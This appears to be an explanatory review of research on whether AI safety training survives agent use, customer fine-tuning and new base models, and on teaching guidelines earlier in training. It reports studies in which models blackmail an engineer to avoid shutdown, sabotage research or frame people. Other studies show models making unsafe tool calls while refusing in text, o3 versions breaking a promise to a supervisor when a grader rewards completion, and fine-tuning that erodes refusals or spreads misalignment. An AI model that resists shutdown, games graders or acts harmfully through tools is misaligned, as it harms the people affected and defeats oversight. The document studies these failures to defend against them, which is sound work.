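An agent is a model that can call tools to take actions such as sending emails, running code or moving money. In one evaluation, Jagadeesh and colleagues measured deceptive tool use, which the trait conversations had not specifically targeted. The trait-trained model misbehaved in 67.8% of cases, compared with 91.3% for the comparison model. The training partly carried over to tool use, but the model still misbehaved too often to be trusted with a bank account.

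In tests on fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. At the time, the great majority of Anthropic's data for teaching good conduct was ordinary chat-based RLHF data without tool use, which had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat.

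The researchers then looked for training that would close the gap. They used three tests in which Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 very similar scenarios where it always behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

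About 3 million tokens of plain chats did as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests. In these chats, a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and the model gave a thoughtful answer without using tools. The model trained on them also behaved better in a broader check for misconduct. The result depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's guidelines more closely, the rate of misconduct rose to 19%.

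These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same requests in reinforcement learning. They also found that listing tools in ordinary safety chats, even tools that were useless for the request, substantially reduced misconduct by agents.

The reward model from Anthropic's RLHF helped less. When the researchers used its scores to choose training examples from the near-copies, the result was worse than the 15% they got by filtering out bad conduct. They believe the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at evaluating these situations. Wu and colleagues could reuse a reward model in another language because a good summary has similar qualities in both, but a reward model trained on chats may never have been trained to evaluate whether an agent should send a threatening email.

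Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) also measured the gap between what finished models say and what they do. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, they gave five open models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first as plain chat and then with tools available. The tools could, for example, place a trade, retrieve a patient's record or change a student's grade. A call counted as unsafe under fixed rules, for instance if it lacked a required approval. The table shows how often each model refused in chat, and how often it then made an unsafe call for a request it had refused.

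| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | With a neutral system prompt | With safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

The second column averages results across three kinds of system prompt, including one that encouraged tool use. Safety reminders reduced unsafe calls for every model, and by a lot for Gemma, but didn't eliminate them. Command R's low rate is less reassuring than it looks, because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

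Part of the gap may come from wording, because the versions with tools asked for specific tools by name and the chat versions did not. Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models for the kind of refusal signal that Oppong and colleagues had studied, and found that it was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present. Restoring the signal prevented some of the unsafe calls, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

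Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that all six models they tested sometimes declined a harmful request in text while carrying it out with a tool call in the same response. With safety reminders in the system prompt, 219 such cases remained. A developer who reads only the text of an agent's replies would count these cases as successful refusals.

### Which changes matter most

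No experiment has changed the topic, the language and the form of interaction in the same model, so any ranking of the three is rough. A change of topic seems to do the least harm. Training on health conversations reduced cheating at programming, and a reward model for Reddit summaries also worked on summaries of news. The effect of a change of language depends heavily on the behaviour. Avoiding toxic text and writing good summaries transferred well between widely used languages, but refusals transferred poorly to languages with little training text.

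Safety training has carried over worst from answering to acting. In Gupta and colleagues' study, models made unsafe tool calls for between a tenth and a half of the requests they had refused in chat, even though the language and topics were the same. But Kutasov and colleagues' advice chats show that training without tools can improve an agent if it teaches the right thing. A developer who turns a chatbot into an agent can't assume that its safety training still works, and may have to add more.

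It is also somewhat unclear which tests count as new. A test of cheating at programming looks very different from a conversation about Crohn's disease, but honesty helps in both. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their evaluations may draw on the same underlying tendencies as the training, and regard this as part of what they set out to show. Good results on the 53 evaluations are therefore weaker evidence of how a model will perform in a new use that depends on some other quality, such as tact or knowledge of local law.

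Training also tends to improve evaluation scores more easily than behavior in real use. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations drew on real user conversations or reports. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of those, but by an average of only 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 for the whole set. Training on scenarios much like a test's can widen the gap between test scores and behavior elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. After its models had improved on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic tested agents in a wide range of other simulated workplaces and again found harmful behavior.

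## Experiments on what survives when the weights change

A model used in a new language or with a new tool still has the weights its developer trained, but the weights change when a customer fine-tunes a copy or the developer moves to a new base model.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Customers usually fine-tune a chatbot on examples of the work they want it to do, and these examples rarely include refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested how this affects a model's safety training. They fine-tuned two chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, on public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, in 11 categories such as fraud and malware. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and a score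 of 5 counted as a failure.

One pass through the Alpaca dataset raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and the Dolly dataset raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Llama 2 Chat's failure rate rose from less than 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally made the damage worse.

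Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a chatbot to tutor high-school students and assumes the original safety training will still work. The company would have no reason to notice that the safety training had weakened, because the chatbot would still be good at tutoring. Someone can also fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards deliberately, with far less work than it took the developer to add them.

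Both chatbots are out of date, but newer open models behave similarly. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 3,000 random examples from the Dolly dataset. The model's failure rate on a standard set of harmful requests rose from 2.1% to 12.7%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 3.2% to 9.8%.

Even training on simple tasks unrelated to safety can make a chatbot worse at refusing harmful requests. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of each of five chatbots for each of four tasks, including sorting news stories by topic and answering yes-or-no questions. The average failure rate rose from 32.2% to 39.9%. Teaching Qwen2.5 7B to sort film reviews into positive and negative raised its rate from 31.7% to 49.2%. But GLM-4 9B hardly changed on average, and Llama 3 8B failed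 slightly less often after training on the yes-or-no questions.

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten customised models with the chatbots they came from. The test was 1,000 harmful requests disguised, for example, as role play, so even the original models often failed.

| Original model | Customised for | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Russian | 40.5% | 32.1% |
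| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical consultation | 54.2% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Financial reasoning | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Role play | 58.1% | 74.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | Reasoning and science | 25.7% | 58.0% |
| Phi-4 | Clinical medicine | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2B | Japanese | 22.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemma 7B | Korean | 34.0% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | Programming | 65.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | Mathematics | 50.9% | 61.1% |
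| Average | | 44.5% | 53.8% |

Nine of the ten got worse, by 3 to 32 percentage points. The models differ in data, training and purpose, so the table can't show why the Phi-4-mini copy lost so much more than the others.

These rates also depend heavily on who or what judges the answers. In most of their tests, Wang and colleagues used a small model trained to spot harmful answers, which put the failure rate of the fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5 7B at about 43%. A second AI judge found only 80 failures in a sample of 2,400 answers, or about 3%. Both judges rated the model worse after fine-tuning (the second counted 56 failures before it). Comparing one model before and after fine-tuning, with the same test and the same judge, is therefore much more informative than any single failure rate.

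### Why new training overwrites the old

Qi, Panda and colleagues, some of whom worked on the 2023 study, later proposed a cause. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), they argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. When Llama 2 Chat received harmful test requests, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Such an opening can prevent most harmful answers even in the Llama 2 base model, which has no safety training. When the researchers started each of the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

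In Lin and colleagues' comparison, chat models differed from their base models mostly near the start of an answer. A training run can therefore make a model look safe by raising the probability of a few opening words.

Neither step of the classic recipe extends the change further into the answer. In supervised fine-tuning, people write examples that refuse from the first word, since nobody would naturally start to help and then stop. Reinforcement learning scores only the model's own answers. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, hardly any of those answers start badly, so training has almost nothing to penalise.

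Fine-tuning on a customer's examples, in which every answer starts helping at once, could easily undo a change of this kind. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the probabilities of the opening tokens most, but they measured this on data chosen to undo the refusals. They think harmless data works similarly, which is plausible but less certain.

Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary direct preference optimisation with a version that trains in stages. It reports that the staged version made unsafe tokens much less likely throughout the answer, and that the effect was 2.7 times as strong between the 20th and 100th tokens.

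Bach and colleagues favour another explanation, called elasticity, in which a fine-tuned chatbot tends to spring back towards its base model because pretraining uses far more text than post-training. To see which examples cause this, the team measured each example's gradient, which shows how strongly training on it would change the weights. They then fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5 7B on 3,000 examples of different kinds. The failure rate was 18.4% for the copy trained on examples with the largest gradients and 5.8% for the one trained on examples with middling gradients. The large-gradient copy's answers were also closer to the base model's and further from the original chatbot's, as elasticity predicts, though the differences were modest.

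The examples with large gradients mostly called for very short answers, such as a category or a name, where the chatbot would have written a paragraph. This may be why sorting film reviews did so much harm. It also fits the idea about opening tokens, since a one-word answer and a paragraph differ from the first word. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists both explanations and adds that safety training may depend on a small share of the weights, which later training can easily disturb.

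The old behaviour may survive fine-tuning but be hidden. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that had trained on long worked reasoning. Both gave harmful answers to 29% of one set of requests. A prompt-based defence cut this to 1% but lowered scores on school mathematics problems by 11 percentage points. The researchers then removed the parts of each network that were most active in reasoning but not in safe answers. This made the models clearly safer, whereas removing random parts made no difference.

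If that is right, a repair only has to restore a behaviour rather than teach it again, which should take less training. The evidence is imperfect, though. According to the paper, models of this type did not start from safety-trained chatbots, so some of the hidden caution may come from pretraining.

### When narrow training spreads

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning can make a model answer badly on subjects unrelated to its fine-tuning data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to complete code with security flaws in it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts that the model then gave bad answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from an ordinary failure of safety training because the model may still refuse a plainly harmful request, so a customer who checked only for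 refusals could miss it.

A company wouldn't normally train on bad examples on purpose, but it might by accident. A software firm's old code may be full of security holes, and an archive of customer advice may contain a lot of bad advice. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* summarises other experiments that produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. The effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and even a very small set of added weights was enough to cause it.

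Misalignment from narrow training spreads unevenly, which makes it harder to test for. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model can go wrong on some questions and remain fine on others. They could partly predict which questions would be affected from the model's internal activity on them before the narrow training. They also varied the training schedule, but found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

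Further training on good data may only partly undo the damage. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example from an image-describing model. After narrow training, the model described a skydiving scene that wasn't in the picture, and a judge scored the answer 95 for misalignment. After further training on harmless examples, its answer was judgemental and relied on stereotypes, and the score was 55. The trait training that Jagadeesh and colleagues tested offers some protection in advance, because it kept most of the damage from bad medical advice within medicine.

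### Imitation forgets more than reinforcement learning

Most customers fine-tune by imitation, which may damage a model's older abilities more than reinforcement learning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chatbot to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions and use tools. They trained some copies by imitation and others by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. They then tested the copies on older abilities, such as general knowledge, programming and following instructions.

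When reinforcement learning and imitation reached the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning had damaged the old abilities much less. In mathematics, even a small gain from imitation came with a sharp loss in other abilities.

To find out why, the team built a much smaller version of the problem. A small network was shown a handwritten digit and had to name any digit with the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. The copies trained by imitation learned from labels that arbitrarily favoured some of the correct digits, whereas the copies trained by reinforcement learning could settle on any correct answer. The team measured forgetting on a separate task, recognising items of clothing.

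Reinforcement learning mostly kept the correct answers that the network already tended to give, so the network changed less. The copies trained by imitation had to learn a different set of answers, which were no more correct. The KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task alone, predicted forgetting very well in this small network and fairly well in the language models, where it accounted for about 71% of the variation.

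How far training moves the network from its original behavior affects forgetting more than the training method does. When the researchers chose correct labels as close as possible to what the network already tended to produce, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Imitating the answers of a copy already trained by reinforcement learning worked as well as reinforcement learning. A customer could therefore have the chatbot write its own answers, keep the good ones and train on those, instead of using another source's answers.

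This fits Bach and colleagues' results, since examples with large gradients are the ones furthest from what the model would have written. But Shenfeld and colleagues tested general abilities, not refusals, so the benefit for safety training is still an inference.

### Later reinforcement learning can change what good conduct depends on

A model can also keep its abilities and score well while its reason for behaving well changes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. These were saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at ability and included no safety training. The researchers asked whether the model did what its users and developers wanted or what would be rewarded by the grader, the automatic process that scores answers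 in training. The two are usually the same, so ordinary behaviour doesn't show which one the model is following.

The team therefore fine-tuned one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost but OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. They fine-tuned another copy of each on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then got a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task.

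| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader from the documents. A second test, which involved falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

The team also used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 tests, the preference for the grader grew during the run, while preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two. Because these versions had no safety training, the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

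The result still matters for anyone who adds reinforcement learning to a finished model. The model may pass the old tests because it expects them to be graded, then behave differently where it expects no grader. Repeating the guideline training may not fix this. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training could teach the model what graders reward in certain situations without changing the underlying tendency.

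### Repairs that avoid repeating the whole stage

The simplest repair is to mix examples of refusals into the customer's data. Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose failure rate had risen from 5.5% to 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The rate was 21.8% with 250 safety examples in the mix, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000. Even the best result reversed less than half of the increase, and adding more examples soon stopped helping. The researchers point out that the original model had learned its refusals through RLHF, while the repair relied on imitation alone.

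Leaving out the most damaging examples requires no safety data. Bach and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on four tasks in a row, using only the 20% of examples whose gradients were closest to the middle in size. The failure rate was 6.0%, compared with 16.6% for the baseline. Training on a random 20% gave 11.8%, so nearly half of the improvement came from using less data. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was even safer but lowered task performance by a point or two.

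Other methods limit how the weights can move. In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues propose penalising large changes to the opening tokens' probabilities. SafeLoRA removes the parts of the customer's weight changes that seem to harm safety, and SaLoRA builds a fixed safety component into the fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues compared both on customised copies of Qwen2.5 7B, which failed 47.5% of the time without either method. SafeLoRA reduced the rate to 40.6% and SaLoRA to 36.8%, close to the original chatbot's 35.4%. Neither meaningfully changed accuracy on the customer's task.

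A provider can also leave the customer's training alone and correct the model afterwards. NeST, the method that Behrouzi and colleagues tested on the ten customised models, works as follows:

1. The provider runs harmful and harmless prompts through the original chatbot and records the activity of its neurons, the small units that make up each layer. A simple classifier picks out the neurons that respond unusually strongly to harmful prompts.
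2. An algorithm groups neurons that respond to similar prompts. The provider does these first two steps once for each original model.
3. The provider takes the customised copy, freezes everything except the selected neurons, and trains one shared adjustment for each group. The training data pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.
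4. The provider adds the adjustments to the weights. The repaired model has the same size and speed as before.

The average failure rate of the ten customised models fell from 53.8% to 0.8%, and none failed more than 1.6% of the time. The main experiments applied the same method to the original chatbots, using five passes through a training set of 20,000 examples. NeST adjusted about 400,000 numbers on average, compared with 7.6 billion when the team trained all the weights, and it didn't require anyone to compare answers.

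The original models had failed 44.5% of the time, so the method did much more than restore the safety lost in fine-tuning. It is, in effect, a small new round of safety training. The training requests were plain and the test requests were disguised, but both came from the same collection, so the method may work less well against other kinds of attack. The provider would also have to check that the medical copy was still as good at medicine.

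SafeGene needs even less work for each copy. Wang and colleagues first make a less safe version of a chatbot and train an adapter, a small set of added weights, to make that version answer like the original. They keep the adapter only in the layers that react most to harmful requests. For each customised copy, they then use a few examples from the customer's field to adjust one number per layer, which sets how strongly the adapter acts there. Across the twenty copies, the average failure rate fell from 39.9% to 28.4%, slightly below its level before customisation, and accuracy on the tasks stayed at about 90%. The tests covered single text requests, not long conversations or tool use.

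In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) also removed the adjustment for each customer. They trained a single patch against a model whose safety was steadily getting worse, so that the patch would work on both lightly and heavily altered copies. Applying it takes about half a second and doesn't require access to the customer's data. Accuracy on summarising, database queries and mathematics changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. In the safety tests, the training data included harmful material, a harder case than ordinary customisation, and at least 94% of the answers were safe after the repair.

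All three corrections train a model to refuse. A customer whose fine-tuning has made a chatbot overconfident or rude would need a different patch, with examples of the behaviour the chatbot lost. It isn't clear that a patch for refusals would help with emergent misalignment either, since models with that problem may already refuse harmful requests.

### Carrying post-training to a new base model

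A correction that works on many copies of one model suggests a bolder idea, which is to move the whole effect of post-training to another base model. Post-training turns one set of weights into another, so a developer can subtract the old base model's weights from the old chatbot's and add the difference to a new base model:

new chatbot = new base model + (old chatbot − old base model)

Suppose a weight was 0.30 in the old base model and 0.34 in the old chatbot. To make the new chatbot, the developer adds the difference, 0.04, to the same weight in the new base model, so 0.27 becomes 0.31. The developer repeats this for every weight, without any training.

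*Chat Vector* (2023) applies this to languages. The researchers took versions of Llama 2 that had been pretrained further on text in another language, then added the difference in weights between Llama 2 Chat and the Llama 2 base model. These models answered in the new language and also declined inappropriate requests in it. Results were best when the researchers fine-tuned the model before adding the difference. This is encouraging because refusals trained only in English carry over poorly to some languages. It suggests that further pretraining in a language may help the old safety training work there.

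*ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) describes weight mixing as a way to post-train a model at "zero cost". The arithmetic costs almost nothing, but someone must already have paid for the original post-training, and the new chatbot still needs testing.

The addition makes sense only if each weight has roughly the same function in both base models. That is a reasonable assumption when the new base model is the old one with more pretraining, as in the language experiments. If the new model has more layers or a different design, the two lists of weights don't match up. If it has the same design but was pretrained again from random weights, the lists have the same length, but a weight in one has no particular relation to the weight in the same position in the other. NeST and SafeGene have a similar limit, because both require the customised copy to have the same structure as the original.

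Adding a fixed weight difference can have too weak or too strong an effect, even between closely related models. Li and colleagues describe this problem in earlier methods that repair customised models this way. Adding too little of the difference leaves harmful behaviour in place, while adding too much worsens performance on the customer's task. A developer who uses this method for a successor model may have to try several strengths.

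Training data is easier to transfer between models than weights are, because it doesn't depend on the network's design. Behrouzi and colleagues used the same 20,000 safety examples to train all the weights of ten chatbots from four companies, and all ten ended with failure rates of 2.1% or less. Developers can train a successor model on old example answers in the same way.

The developer can start the successor's training with old comparisons, or with the reward model trained on them, but will still want new comparisons of the successor's own answers.

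### Repeat, patch or test

A base model with a new design, or one pretrained from scratch, needs all of post-training again, though the developer can reuse much of the old data. If the new base model extends the previous one, the developer can add the weight changes from the previous model's post-training to get a quick first version to compare with a properly trained one. A customer who fine-tunes a copy seldom has to repeat RLHF. Choosing the fine-tuning examples carefully and patching the model afterwards can prevent or repair most of the known damage to refusals.

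Testing is necessary after any change to the weights, however harmless the data looks. Qi and colleagues recommend testing every fine-tuned model on a broad set of harmful requests and withholding any model that fails. The requests should cover many categories, since the damage varies between them, and the original model should be tested on the same set for comparison. Open-ended questions can reveal emergent misalignment that refusal tests miss. If the new training used reinforcement learning, some of the tests should look like ordinary work, with no sign that anyone will grade the answers.

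## Experiments that teach guidelines before the final step

Later fine-tuning can weaken a model's adherence to the guidelines it learned in post-training, and safety training on chats may fail when the model is used as an agent. Some researchers have therefore tried teaching guidelines earlier, while the model is still learning to predict documents. Most use midtraining, which is training on document-style text between pretraining and post-training.

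### The case for starting earlier

Post-training can't include examples of every situation a model will face. Kutasov and colleagues think that in an unfamiliar situation, a model falls back on expectations about AIs that it learned in pretraining, partly from science fiction, where AIs often behave badly. For example, a model told in a test that engineers are about to shut it down treats the text as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go. More examples of good answers would cover only a few more situations, but changing the model's expectations about AIs might improve its behaviour in every situation.

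They tested part of this explanation by changing the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under other names than as Claude. Its safety training seems to have linked good conduct to the character called Claude more than to AIs in general. But the model still misbehaved quite often as Claude, so this can't be the whole explanation.

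In an earlier project, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put human preferences into pretraining itself. A program rated each sentence of the training text for toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned from both kinds of text, and the team always started the model's output with the "good" marker. The output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Models trained with the markers only in the last half or the last tenth of training had higher toxicity scores.

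These models had just 124 million parameters, and the feedback came from programs instead of human judges. The team also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out of the comparison because it wasn't competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows that early feedback works better than the same kind of feedback given late, but not that it works better than a well-run RLHF stage.

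### Documents about AIs that behave well

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added new text to the training data instead of scoring the existing text. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. Other AI models wrote the added text, which consisted of millions of news articles, research papers, stories and textbook chapters in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI acts well in one set of documents and badly in the other. Each set made up about 1% of the training text for one model.

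The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and must choose whether the successor will follow the official specification or secretly share the model's own goals. About two-thirds of the questions had matching documents in the training text. The table gives the share of bad choices before any post-training.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
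|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing the existing discussion of AI, and the benefit extended to questions with no matching documents.

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the ordinary model still chose badly on 34% of the questions with matching documents, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good documents. Post-training hadn't made up for the missing documents. However, its safety examples mostly dealt with harmful requests from users, while the questions were about an AI's own misconduct, so more relevant examples might have narrowed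 the gap. Picking one of two written options is also much easier than behaving well as an agent, and these models were too weak to act as agents.

The documents still worked when they were added late in training. In the comparison of timings, the finished model chose badly 13.2% of the time when the documents ran through all of pretraining and midtraining. It did so 15.2% of the time when a tenth as many appeared only in an extra stage that made up the last 1% of the base model's training. A developer could therefore add such documents to an existing base model. The documents lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points.

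OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a stronger model and found much less benefit. Researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of either the good or the bad documents, then trained it to reason about mathematics, code and other questions. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the good documents still helped a little. On more realistic chat tests, the good and bad documents mostly had similar effects, and both models did as well as or better than one that had seen neither. On tests of agents, all three models had about the same average scores.

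OpenAI suggests that documents about either kind of AI may simply make good conduct a more prominent subject for the model. The experiment left out safety training by design, so it can't show whether the documents would have made that training more effective.

The effect of such training can also fade after further training on ordinary conversations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot to consider animal welfare. A version trained on about 3,000 documents scored 77% on their test, and one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. After training on 5,000 unrelated conversations, both scored about 52%. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens, which made the original comparison uneven, but their lead still disappeared. Tice and colleagues' effect persisted through training on more than two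 million conversations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training explains the difference, since they started from a finished chatbot and Tice and colleagues started from a base model.

### Documents that explain the guidelines

Anthropic's experiments used more specific documents. Kutasov and colleagues had AI models write about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's long description of how Claude should behave and why, and added fictional stories about AIs that behave as it describes. They trained a base model on this material, then on a general set of conversations. With a large, carefully made collection of documents and stories, the model's rate of blackmail in their test fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

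Some of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and narrated its reasons. A story can describe a character's thinking at length, which is hard to do in a chatbot's answers. Documents were also better than chats at teaching the constitution's content. According to the researchers, this is because a base model already learns facts from documents, while a chat about unfamiliar facts may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

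Anthropic then put four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had first learned from the constitution documents, through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that started out better behaved stayed better behaved throughout. This is more encouraging than OpenAI's result, but Anthropic's later training rewarded good conduct, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers. Both results fit the idea that early documents help most if later training encourages the same behavior.

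*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tests that combination directly. The researchers first trained a model on documents about its guidelines, then fine-tuned it on examples of good conduct. Three of the five researchers also worked on Anthropic's study, but *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) checked the results independently. The table gives rates of misconduct in simulated workplaces like the one in the blackmail test, with Baines and colleagues' measurements in brackets.

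| Model | Neither | Examples only | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% (67%) | 48% (48%) | 5% (3%) |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% (51%) | 14% (14%) | 7% (11%) |

For Qwen2.5, the documents made the same examples far more effective. For Qwen3, the examples did most of the work alone.

Baines and colleagues then replaced some of the good examples with bad ones. With 2% bad examples, Qwen2.5's misconduct rate was 31% with the documents and 65% without them. With 20%, the rate was back at 67% even with the documents. The original study had reported more resistance to bad examples, but in that experiment the model's misconduct rate was already about 50% with no bad examples, which doesn't match the 5% the study reports elsewhere for the same training.

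They also repeated a test of whether documents can change what a model learns from the same examples. The documents connected a liking for cream cheese either with affordability or with America, and the later examples only praised cream cheese. To separate a joint effect from two independent ones, they calculated

T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T is how strongly the model favours affordability or America. The result is positive if documents and examples together do more than the sum of their separate effects. Across six models and two values, it was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases and marginally so in one. Llama, for instance, showed a strong effect for America and none for affordability. The documents can shape later learning, but not reliably at this scale.

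### Anthropic's constitution as training material

Anthropic published a new version of Claude's constitution in January 2026. According to the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses the document at various stages of training. Claude also uses it to write several kinds of training data, including data that helps later models learn and understand the constitution, conversations where the constitution might be relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers.

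The classic recipe trains its reward model on rankings, and here an AI does the ranking. Anthropic also uses the constitution to produce judgements for later training, so it doesn't treat the document as a substitute for the final stage.

Outside evidence suggests that training puts the text into the weights. Simon Willison (2026) recounts in a blog post how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values that wasn't in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training.

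Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has applied their methods to every production model since Opus 4.5. In their shorter account, they report that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never used blackmail in the test, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Anthropic changed its examples, reinforcement learning and documents over the same period, so the improvement can't be credited to the documents alone.

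### A charter for ship dispatchers

Reciting a guideline is no guarantee of following it, and Baines and colleagues designed their main experiment to separate the two. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to ships' crews. A dispatcher could follow either of two rules:

- Under the Charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill, has done fewer than three runs that week and holds any specialty the run needs. Among qualifying crews, the run goes to the one with the fewest runs that year, with three further rules for breaking ties. Price doesn't count.
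- Under the profit rule, which the paper calls Coin, the run goes to the cheapest crew.

AI models wrote memos, logbooks, newspaper articles and other documents about dispatchers who follow one of these rules. The team trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a base model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of Charter documents (about 47.5 million tokens, repeated four times), mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. They trained a second copy on documents about the profit rule. They then trained both copies on general conversations and 8,192 examples of the dispatching task. In every example, both rules led to the same choice of crew, so the examples taught the task without showing which rule to follow.

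In test cases where the rules conflicted, the Charter model followed the Charter 90% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents had determined how each model interpreted identical examples, which is the effect supporters of early teaching hope for.

The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher followed the opposite rule. The Charter model's adherence fell to 13%. The profit model chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. Two other models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, also mostly stopped following the Charter. Increasing GLM-4.5-Air's training on Charter documents to a billion tokens made it only slightly more resistant.

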